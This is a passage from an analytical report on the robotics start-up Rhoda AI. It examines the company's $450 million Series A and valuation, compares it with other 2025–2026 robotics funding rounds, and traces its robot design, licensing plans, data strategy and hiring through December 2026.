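If the $1.7 billion is a pre-money valuation, the investors paid 36% more for each share than if it is post-money. Neither reading accounts for the $2.3 billion valuation that one company profile gives for Rhoda.

Rhoda's certificate of incorporation could settle the question, because such certificates normally state the original price of each series of preferred shares and how many the company may issue. Most American companies with venture funding are registered in Delaware, which sells copies to anyone who asks.

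Both columns assume that all $450 million bought new shares at one price. Some of the money may have bought existing shares from founders or employees, in which case Rhoda received less than $450 million. Investors may also have paid different prices at different times. Suppose the first $225 million bought shares at half the final price. At a post-money valuation of $1.7 billion, the later $225 million would buy 13.2% of the company. The earlier $225 million would have bought twice as many shares, or 26.5% of the company. The investors would then own 39.7% in total, although the total investment and the headline valuation would be the same.

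The $1.7 billion also counts ordinary shares at the price of preferred ones, which are usually worth more. When someone buys a start-up, preferred shareholders can typically choose between getting their money back and taking their percentage of the price. Rhoda has not disclosed its terms, but if they are typical and a buyer paid $1 billion, the Series A investors would take back their $450 million rather than 26.5% of the price, which would be $265 million. Everyone else would share the remaining $550 million. The investors would gain by taking their percentage only if the price exceeded $1.7 billion. Ordinary shares lack this protection, so the whole company was probably worth somewhat less than $1.7 billion even to the people who agreed to that valuation.

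### Money raised before the launch

Rhoda seems to have raised about half of the $450 million before March 2026, judging by the "over $225 million" listed on Clera. If the whole $450 million had been additional, Rhoda would have raised at least $675 million by the time it left stealth.

Rhoda AI's job advertisements give much lower totals. *Robot Software Engineer* (2026), posted on 17 March, a week after the launch, gives the amount raised as "over $400M". *Robotics & Control Engineer*, which is undated but probably later, has the same introduction with the figure changed to "over $450M". An employer competing for engineers would have little reason to leave out a third of its funding. The simplest explanation is that $450 million was roughly everything Rhoda had raised, including the $225 million.

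The lower figure in the March advertisement could be a cautious rounding, or it could be older text that Rhoda kept using after the launch. If the text is older, the company already had more than $400 million before it left stealth, and the last investors to join contributed less than $50 million.

Simplify's total of $680 million over three rounds appears to count $225 million twice. Adding $225 million and $450 million gives $675 million, and the remaining $5 million could be a small seed round or rounding. If the $450 million already included the $225 million, the total would be $455 million, which fits "over $450M". This breakdown is inferred, since Simplify doesn't list the three rounds. Stock Analysis gives a total of $450 million, but it may have no record of earlier investments.

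It is less clear whether the early money belonged to the Series A or to a separate round. Clera lists Rhoda's stage as Series A beside the $225 million, which suggests that the money was a first instalment. But the same page advertises a fleet software job of the kind that Simplify says Rhoda was filling in November 2026, so Clera has updated parts of the page since the launch, and the Series A label may be newer than the $225 million figure. Wilson Sonsini, Rhoda's law firm on the deal, described the $450 million as a single Series A, which could still have had several closings.

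The Forbes article of October 2025 put the combined funding of Rhoda and Genesis AI at "hundreds of millions of dollars", which means at least $200 million. Genesis AI had announced $105 million, so by this rough estimate Rhoda must have raised at least $95 million by then.

A Form D would be better evidence, because it lists the total offering and the amount already sold separately. A 2025 filing showing that $225 million of a larger offering had been sold would confirm that the Series A began before the launch. None of the launch coverage cites such a filing.

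Rhoda probably had less than $450 million in the bank on launch day, because money that arrived in 2025 had to pay for computing, salaries and hardware during the stealth period. Some investors may also have promised money they had not yet paid. Figure (2025), for example, described its funding as more than $1 billion in "committed capital".

### The price of a thousand robots

Rhoda has not published its revenue. In his launch interview with Mayfield, Singh estimated that a thousand robots would bring in $100 million a year, the same figure Chaddha used. The $1.7 billion valuation equals 17 years of that revenue, or 21.5 years if the company was valued at $2.15 billion after the round. This comparison favors Rhoda because it ignores the cost of building, repairing and running the robots, and because the company did not have a thousand of them.

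The robots may not last 17 years either. According to TBPN Digest, Singh wanted Rhoda's hardware to work reliably for three years. At $100,000 a year, a robot that lasted exactly that long would bring in $300,000. Rhoda would need 1,500 such robots to take in the $450 million it had raised, and about 5,700 to take in $1.7 billion.

Investors in a young company hope it will grow and that someone will later pay several times its annual revenue for it. They don't expect to recover the company's price from its first thousand machines. At five times revenue, a $1.7 billion company needs sales of $340 million a year, or 3,400 robots at Singh's price. A tenfold return would require a $17 billion valuation and sales of 34,000 robots a year, or somewhat more if later rounds dilute the investors' shares.

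*London robotics startup Humanoid raises $152M Series A* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Humanoid, which makes wheeled robots, claims to have exactly that many pre-orders. A fleet of this size is therefore within the industry's ambitions. But customers can often cancel a pre-order at little cost, and the robots still have to work once they arrive.

Singh's price also limits which factories would save money. Wooten estimates that staffing a workstation for three shifts costs $200,000 to $300,000 a year, or about $67,000 to $100,000 per shift. A factory that runs one shift a day would save nothing by paying $100,000 for a robot. With two shifts, it would save between $33,000 and $100,000 a year if the robot did all the work without help. Rhoda's best early customers are therefore businesses that run most of the day and struggle to fill the later shifts.

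### Manual labour as a market

Singh puts manual labour in the United States at $4 trillion to $5 trillion a year, though he acknowledged that the figure depends on how one counts. His estimate includes far more than factory and warehouse work. At an average of $50,000 per worker, it would cover 80 million to 100 million people, at least half of the roughly 160 million Americans with jobs.

During the interview, Chaddha said that even 10% of the world market would be worth a trillion dollars, compared with about $600 billion for some software markets. At $100,000 per robot, that would mean ten million robots. Synaptic's *Tip-Offs*, a newsletter about start-ups, puts Figure's production at roughly one humanoid an hour. At that rate, a factory working day and night would need more than 1,100 years to build ten million, so a successful company would have to add factories on an enormous scale.

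The market also shrinks when robots do the work more cheaply. If robots that cost a third to a half as much as people replaced all $10 trillion of the world's manual labour, their makers would receive about $3.3 trillion to $5 trillion.

A sales forecast would start with particular jobs and estimate, for each one, how many workstations run at least two shifts, the share of those where Rhoda's robot could do the work reliably, and the share of owners willing to buy from Rhoda rather than a competitor. Reliability is the hardest of these to estimate without failure rates from Rhoda's trials.

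The $10 trillion total does support the narrower argument that demand is unlikely to hold Rhoda back. Sales of $340 million a year would be only about 0.003% of it. An investor could think Singh's estimate ten times too high and still see room for a $1.7 billion company. The investment depends much more on whether the robots work and how much they cost to build.

### Other robotics rounds in 2025 and 2026

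Rhoda raised its money during an investment boom. Start-ups in robotics and physical AI raised a record $18.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to data from PitchBook, a research firm that tracks private investment, cited by Fortune (2026). Rhoda's Series A equals about 2.4% of that total.

Generalist AI is the closest comparison because it was also founded in 2024 and develops AI models for robots. Bloomberg Government reports that it raised $400 million in June 2026 at a post-money valuation of $2 billion. Its pre-money valuation was therefore $1.6 billion, 28% more than Rhoda's, which was probably $1.25 billion three months earlier.

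Before Rhoda's launch, investors had given other robotics start-ups similar valuations, including one without sales. Contrary Research puts FieldAI's valuation at $2 billion in August 2025. When FieldAI announced its $405 million that month, it said customers were rapidly adopting its software. The Bot Company, which develops household robots, also reached $2 billion in 2025. It had not released a product, and an earlier investment had valued it at $550 million, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Former Cruise CEO Vogt's robotics startup valued at $2 billion*.

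Several companies that had demonstrated more than Rhoda received lower valuations. Standard Bots was already making robot arms on Long Island when it raised $200 million at a $1 billion valuation (Dina, *Standard Bots hits $1bn valuation in $200M robotics raise*, 2026). Walden Robotics, which grew out of a Toyota research laboratory, had a robot working eight-hour shifts in a trial at a Toyota plant. It was valued at $1.1 billion (InternetUA, *Американський стартап-розробник роботів Walden Robotics оцінили у $1,1 млрд*, 2026). Humanoid was valued at $1.35 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories*, 2026).

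Genesis AI shows how quickly valuations could rise. In June 2026, it unveiled Eno, a wheeled robot that it trains with data from $300 sensor gloves (Popa, 2026, *Genesis AI bets wheels beat legs in the robot race*). Five months later, it raised $500 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *Genesis AI raises $500m at a $3.5bn valuation for its Eno robot*), about twice Rhoda's valuation in March.

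| Company | Date | Money raised | Valuation | Stage | Product status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Bot Company | March 2025 | $150 million | $2 billion | Not given | Not released |
| Genesis AI | July 2025 | $105 million | Not given | Seed | In development |
| FieldAI | August 2025 | $405 million in two rounds | $2 billion | Series A | Software in use by customers |
| Figure | September 2025 | Over $1 billion | $39 billion | Series C | Humanoids used at a BMW plant |
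| Rhoda AI | March 2026 | $450 million | $1.7 billion | Series A | Customer trials |
| Generalist AI | June 2026 | $400 million | $2 billion | Not given | Developing robot models |
| Standard Bots | June 2026 | $200 million | $1 billion | Not given | Making robot arms |
| Humanoid | July 2026 | $152 million | $1.35 billion | Series A | 34,000 pre-orders claimed |
| Walden Robotics | July 2026 | About $300 million | $1.1 billion | Seed | Customer trials |
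| Genesis AI | November 2026 | $500 million | $3.5 billion | Series A | Robot unveiled |

Mind Robotics is hard to compare with the other companies in the table because Synaptic gives only a combined total for its three rounds, of more than $1 billion. The company began as a project inside the electric-car maker Rivian, which became its first customer. Rhoda had no parent company to guarantee it a factory where it could test its robots.

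Rhoda's round was unusual mainly for its size relative to the company's valuation. If all the valuations are post-money, investors in the round received 26.5% of Rhoda, compared with 20% at Generalist and Standard Bots, 14% at Genesis and 11% at Humanoid. Walden sold about 27%, but in a seed round. Rhoda may have needed more money because it was developing a large video model and a robot at the same time. Its percentage may also look high because the $450 million apparently combines more than one closing, whereas some of the other figures cover a single investment.

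#### Whether it was a record

TBPN Digest calls Rhoda's round "an unusually large debut", and Sig AI, a business directory, ranks it among the largest Series A rounds ever for a robotics AI company. Both descriptions are fair, since Rhoda announced 30 times the $15 million that Simplify uses as its benchmark for a Series A.

Figure had raised more than twice as much in a single round six months before Rhoda's Series A. But Figure was already an established company raising its Series C, so other young companies are a more useful comparison. Genesis left stealth with less than a quarter of Rhoda's total. FieldAI had raised only 10% less than Rhoda by August 2025, and Contrary Research still lists it as a Series A company.

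Whether Rhoda had the best-funded debut in robotics also depends on what counts as part of a debut. If the $450 million includes everything Rhoda raised in stealth, it should be compared with the total other start-ups had raised when they first announced their plans, rather than with their latest round. Rhoda may have raised $225 million or less in new money in March 2026, and Walden raised more than that in its seed round four months later.

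## How Rhoda said it would spend the money, and what it had done by December 2026

In its launch release, Rhoda AI said it would spend the $450 million on research and engineering, more industrial deployments and customer pilots, and a larger team in generative AI, computer vision and robotics. It gave no amounts or dates for any of these.

Rhoda AI also listed manufacturing as an area of investment in its job advertisements. It wrote in *Fullstack Engineer* that it was investing aggressively in model research, infrastructure, hardware development and "manufacturing scale-up", and it used the same wording in its August 2026 advertisements.

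By a rough estimate, manufacturing could add substantially to Rhoda's costs. In August Clera listed Rhoda jobs with salaries from $170,000 to $300,000. At $300,000 each, including benefits, 73 employees might cost about $22 million a year. A June job listing on Built In involved training models across "thousands of GPUs", the processors that do most AI computing. Renting 2,000 of them at an assumed $2 an hour would cost about $35 million a year. Half of the $450 million would cover both costs for almost four years. But building 1,000 robots at an assumed $100,000 each would take another $100 million, most of it before the robots earned any money.

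### Rhoda's own robot

Singh said on launch day that no existing robot met his requirements. According to TBPN Digest, he wanted a machine that could keep lifting 25 kilograms through a full working day, run reliably for three years and move in ways an AI model could accurately simulate.

Wooten told Koetsier about similar problems. Many of the humanoids that Rhoda surveyed could lift only about three kilograms, and a maker that advertised ten might mean the peak load rather than the rated load, which a robot can handle continuously. The difference comes largely from heat, because an electric motor's torque rises roughly in proportion to the current, while the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current. Simplify lists Rhoda's targets as 25 kilograms rated and 40 kilograms peak, using both arms. The heavier load needs 1.6 times the torque but produces about 2.6 times the heat,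 which a motor may withstand for a few seconds but not for a whole shift.

The reliability target is demanding too. A robot that works around the clock for three years runs for about 26,000 hours. At two minutes per cycle, the limit Rhoda reported for its launch evaluation, that is nearly 790,000 cycles. Wooten said a factory couldn't accept an actuator (the motor and gears that drive a joint) burning out every week.

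He also said that almost no humanoids had the safety certification they would need to work in factories or warehouses. The industrial arms that Rhoda buys do have it, but they can't reach far beyond their fixed base. Rhoda decided to develop a humanoid on wheels because it found nothing on the market that combined reach, strength, reliability and certification.

#### Why elastic joints are harder to model

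TBPN Digest describes Singh's mechanical requirement as "linear kinematics". The term is loose, because the geometry of any arm with rotating joints involves sines and cosines, which are not linear. Singh seems to be concerned about elasticity, since the digest contrasts his design with systems that bend or give way under a load.

In a perfectly stiff joint, the motor's angle determines the joint's angle. If the gears turn the joint once for every N turns of the motor, a motor angle of θ gives a joint angle of θ/N. In an elastic joint, the load twists the mechanism as well:

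q = θ/N − τ/k

Here q is the joint angle, τ is the torque from the load and k is the stiffness of the joint.

If each arm carries half of a 25-kilogram load 0.7 metres from the shoulder, the torque at the shoulder is about 86 newton-metres, ignoring the weight of the arm. With a stiffness of 10,000 newton-metres per radian, the gripper sags by about six millimetres. An empty gripper would not sag, so the same motor command leads to different positions. Software can correct for this if it is given the weight, but a full box can look the same as an empty one on camera.

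The correction is simple arithmetic as long as the stiffness, k, stays constant, but in a non-linear joint it changes with the load. Friction and slack in the gears can also make the joint's position depend on which direction it last moved. A model then needs examples of different weights, speeds and directions to predict where the gripper will go.

Elastic arms also vibrate when they stop. The arm in this example would swing about six times per second, while Rhoda's video loop repeats only two to five times per second, so a correction based on one camera image could arrive when the gripper is swinging the other way. A faster controller can damp the vibration, and one of the June jobs on Built In involved firmware that synchronises the humanoid's joints to within a millisecond. But that controller also works better when the joints behave predictably.

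This helps explain Singh's comparison with Apple, which designs its hardware and operating system together. Rhoda's system has to turn a predicted video into joint movements, and a stiff arm makes it easier to learn how to do this from a small amount of robot data. But a stiff arm also transmits shocks and can hit harder. Some robot designers add springs to absorb impacts and to measure force from how far the springs bend. Rhoda would need other ways to limit force when its robot works near people.

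### Selling work and licensing the model

Singh welcomed Chaddha's phrase "Labor as a Service" in their Mayfield interview, but neither man described a contract, and Rhoda has not published its prices. If Rhoda keeps ownership of the robots, the customer avoids a large purchase and much of the risk that they will perform poorly. Rhoda would have to finance each robot, repair it and probably go without payment while it was broken, so the three-year reliability target would matter as much to Rhoda's finances as to its customers.

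Licensing needs much less money for each new customer. Rhoda's release gave few details of its plan to license FutureVision, but Singh said on launch day that customers would be able to use the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to it, and run it on machines they already own, such as KUKA arms.

Robot.com, a delivery-robot company, is the kind of business that might want a licence. In June 2026 it launched a wheeled humanoid that runs on an outside laboratory's model. The Next Web's *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* reports that each deployment takes eight to twelve weeks, that some tasks need 50 hours of data, and that the company expects about 70% autonomy at first, with remote operators helping with the rest. An outside model can therefore save a robot maker years of research but still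 leave a lot of work at each site. Rhoda seems to expect the same, because a job it advertised on Built In involved working with customers to adapt its models and test them in real environments.

#### Competing with its own customers

Running Rhoda's model on KUKA arms in a factory creates little conflict between Rhoda and KUKA. KUKA still sells the arms, and better software might help it sell more. But a maker of wheeled humanoids that used Rhoda's model would depend on a competitor for the most important part of its product. It might have to show Rhoda how its robots perform and what its customers want, and it could suspect Rhoda of saving the best version of the model for its own robot. Rhoda would also strengthen a rival every time it improved the model.

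Singh explains Rhoda's decision to make hardware by his rule of building only what he cannot buy. Wooten said that if a suitable robot existed, "we would just buy it". Their reasoning explains the decision well, and it implies that Rhoda might stop making hardware if another manufacturer produced a suitable robot.

However, this answer gives a competing robot maker little reason to trust Rhoda in the meantime, and it becomes less convincing as Rhoda invests in manufacturing. Once Rhoda has paid for production lines, it will want to keep them busy even if someone else offers a better robot, much as Infinera had to keep its chip plant busy. The comparison with Apple doesn't help, because Apple does not license the iPhone's operating system to other phone makers.

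Rhoda has commercial reasons to keep the whole system in-house. Koetsier mentioned a report by the venture firm Bessemer that found robotics companies with both hardware and software had the advantage at this stage. He thought one reason was the training data they collect from their own machines. Licensing could give Rhoda data from many more robots, but only if licensees agreed to share it, and competitors have the least reason to agree. Factory owners and makers of fixed arms are therefore the most natural first licensees. Rhoda was recruiting for its licensing plan in June but had apparently not named a partner by early December.

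### The data flywheel

A flywheel is a heavy wheel that is hard to start but keeps turning once it has gained speed. Patnam and Singh both use the word for the growing advantage they expect from deployed robots. As Singh explained it to Chaddha, the process would work roughly like this:

1. Rhoda chooses a well-defined job that its robots can do with high confidence and that a customer will pay for.
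2. The robots do the job autonomously and record what happens.
3. Rhoda uses the recordings to improve its model.
4. The improved model makes the robots more reliable and lets them take on a wider range of jobs.
5. Rhoda deploys more robots, which collect more varied recordings.

Rhoda plans to start with a few factory jobs, but Singh expects the range to keep widening until the robots can do "fully general tasks". This is how he reconciles the narrow start with his claim that robotics may be the biggest market ever.

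Rhoda was building the software for this process in the summer. Rhoda AI's *Senior Fleet Software Engineer* (2026) is a job advertisement, posted on 13 August, for someone to move data from the company's robots to the cloud for monitoring, debugging and model training. The engineer would also help automate remote software updates, releasing them in stages and restoring the old version if something went wrong. These precautions matter because training a model on new examples can make it worse at a job it used to do well.

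Rhoda should be able to collect a lot of data easily. If it trained its video model on 200 years of footage, 200 robots working around the clock would record as much in one year. But most of those recordings would look alike. According to Moonshots Podcast's *moonshots ep188 humanoid robots home transcript* (2025), robots that the humanoid maker 1X put on repetitive work stopped learning a task after about 20 to 40 hours. 1X sells home robots, so it has a reason to stress the limits of factory data, but the problem is plausible.

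It also fits Patnam's argument better than it first appears to. At two minutes per cycle, a robot completes 1,200 cycles in 40 hours, so a problem that occurs once in 10,000 cycles would probably not have happened yet. The robot could learn nearly everything about ordinary cartons in its first week and still have much to learn from rare ones over the following years.

A robot doesn't learn the right movement from recordings of failures alone. A person can steer it through a better attempt, but that brings back some of the labour Rhoda wants to avoid. Another method is reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries different actions and training favours those that score well. This requires a reliable way of scoring attempts. In June Rhoda was recruiting for both approaches. One job covered systems for teleoperation and demonstrations, and another covered reinforcement learning and the reward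 models that assign the scores.

Rhoda could lose part of its early advantage when it replaces the fixed industrial arms used in its trials with its own robot, which will have wheels, two arms and different joints. The video model could still learn from recordings of the old arms how cartons tear and parts slip. Those recordings would be much less useful to the inverse dynamics model, which would have to learn how the new robot moves.

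Customers have to share their footage and also want to keep the robots. An unreliable robot produces many informative failures, but the customer may return it before Rhoda can learn from them. Rhoda could persuade customers to keep such robots by charging less or sending its own staff to help. The $450 million gives the company time to run deployments at a loss while it collects data, but only as long as the results keep improving.

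### What Rhoda did from March to December 2026

#### Research

Rhoda had apparently published no new research post by early December. The RoboPapers notes describe the same method as the March post and mention no new evaluation. The March post gave no success rates or comparisons with VLAs, and these were still missing.

In June, Rhoda was hiring for research on long-term planning, handling objects that require delicate contact, and compressing models to run on a robot. Some of the advertisements mention publishing papers, so results may follow. The nine months without a post don't show that the research had stalled, since the company worked for 18 months before publishing anything. But there is no public evidence that the model improved after the launch.

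#### Customers and deployments

The best evidence that Rhoda had deployed robots is in its August job advertisements. Rhoda AI's *Fleet Response Engineer* (2026), posted on 10 August, sought someone to monitor faults from robots "deployed at customer sites and in internal testing". The engineer would take over when field technicians couldn't solve a problem and join an on-call rotation. The advertisement for the fleet software engineer, posted three days later, described a "growing fleet of deployed robots".

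Rhoda probably had machines at customer sites by August, since companies don't usually hire engineers to answer emergency calls about robots still in the laboratory. The fleet may have been small, because the company expected to need some night and weekend cover "as the fleet grows", and a large fleet in factories with three shifts would already need cover at all hours. The advertisements also don't show whether the machines were in paid production or trials, or whether they were Rhoda's own robot or the arms it buys.

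Wooten had said Rhoda would ship robots into production during 2026, but by early December the company had apparently not announced that it had done so. According to Simplify's profile, updated in November, Rhoda claims on its website to have customers in the automotive, manufacturing, logistics and online retail industries. None has been publicly named, and Rhoda has published no fleet size, contract or record of hours worked. The automotive firm that SiliconANGLE mentioned at the launch also remains unidentified.

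#### The robot

Rhoda had not publicly launched its own robot by November, according to Simplify. When Koetsier spoke to Wooten, the company's website showed only a torso and perhaps part of a head. Koetsier asked about a name and release date for the robot, and Wooten gave neither.

Rhoda's job listings give some idea of its progress. In June it sought a mechanical engineer for a "Gen 0" humanoid, whose work would include prototyping parts and fitting components from other companies. The robot sounds like an early prototype. Another job was to take the robot's cameras and sensors through three rounds of tests before mass production. Engineers normally use these rounds to check that the design works, then that it meets its requirements, and finally that the production line can make it consistently.

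By 27 August the company was also advertising for someone to build its testing systems. Rhoda AI's *Robotics Test Engineer* (2026) says this work "directly gates what ships", but it doesn't show that any robot had passed the tests. Rhoda has not announced a factory, a manufacturing partner or a production date, so "manufacturing scale-up" may still have meant preparing for production.

#### The team and its move to Mountain View

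Built In showed 20 recent Rhoda openings on 12 June. Grouped by their main duties, they suggest where the company was adding people.

| Type of work | Openings |
|---|---|
| AI models, training and data | 9 |
| Robot hardware, onboard software and testing | 7 |
| Internal tools and cloud systems | 2 |
| Adapting models for customers | 1 |
| Human resources | 1 |

Nearly half the jobs were in AI, which matches what Rhoda told investors and the press in March. The seven robot jobs show how much the company was also spending on hardware, which its release described only as "engineering". These were openings rather than hires, and a single listing can stand for several positions.

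On 11 November, Simplify listed 44 openings at Rhoda. Filling all of them would increase its workforce of 73 by about 60%. Clera had listed only five in August, but the two sites may collect job advertisements differently, so the counts don't show that hiring suddenly accelerated.

Most of the new jobs were in Mountain View, next to Palo Alto. Rhoda AI's *Robot Software Engineer (Simulation)* (2026), posted on 15 April, and *Robot Controls Engineer* (2026), posted a month later, both give Palo Alto as the location. But by 12 June, 15 of the 20 openings on Built In were in Mountain View, as were all five that Clera listed in August. The controls job also moved to Mountain View, where its job number was later used to advertise for a *Robotics & Control Engineer*. That advertisement has since closed.

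The change looks like a move, perhaps to a site with more room to build and test robots. But Rhoda has not announced a move, and it could have kept its Palo Alto office for other work.

Rhoda had apparently announced no senior hires after the launch either. It is not publicly known whether anyone took the head of hardware job that it advertised in June. There were no reports of a founder or senior executive leaving, although a private company can often keep such changes quiet for months. Rhoda had announced no new funding by early December, and Simplify still listed the Series A as its most recent round.
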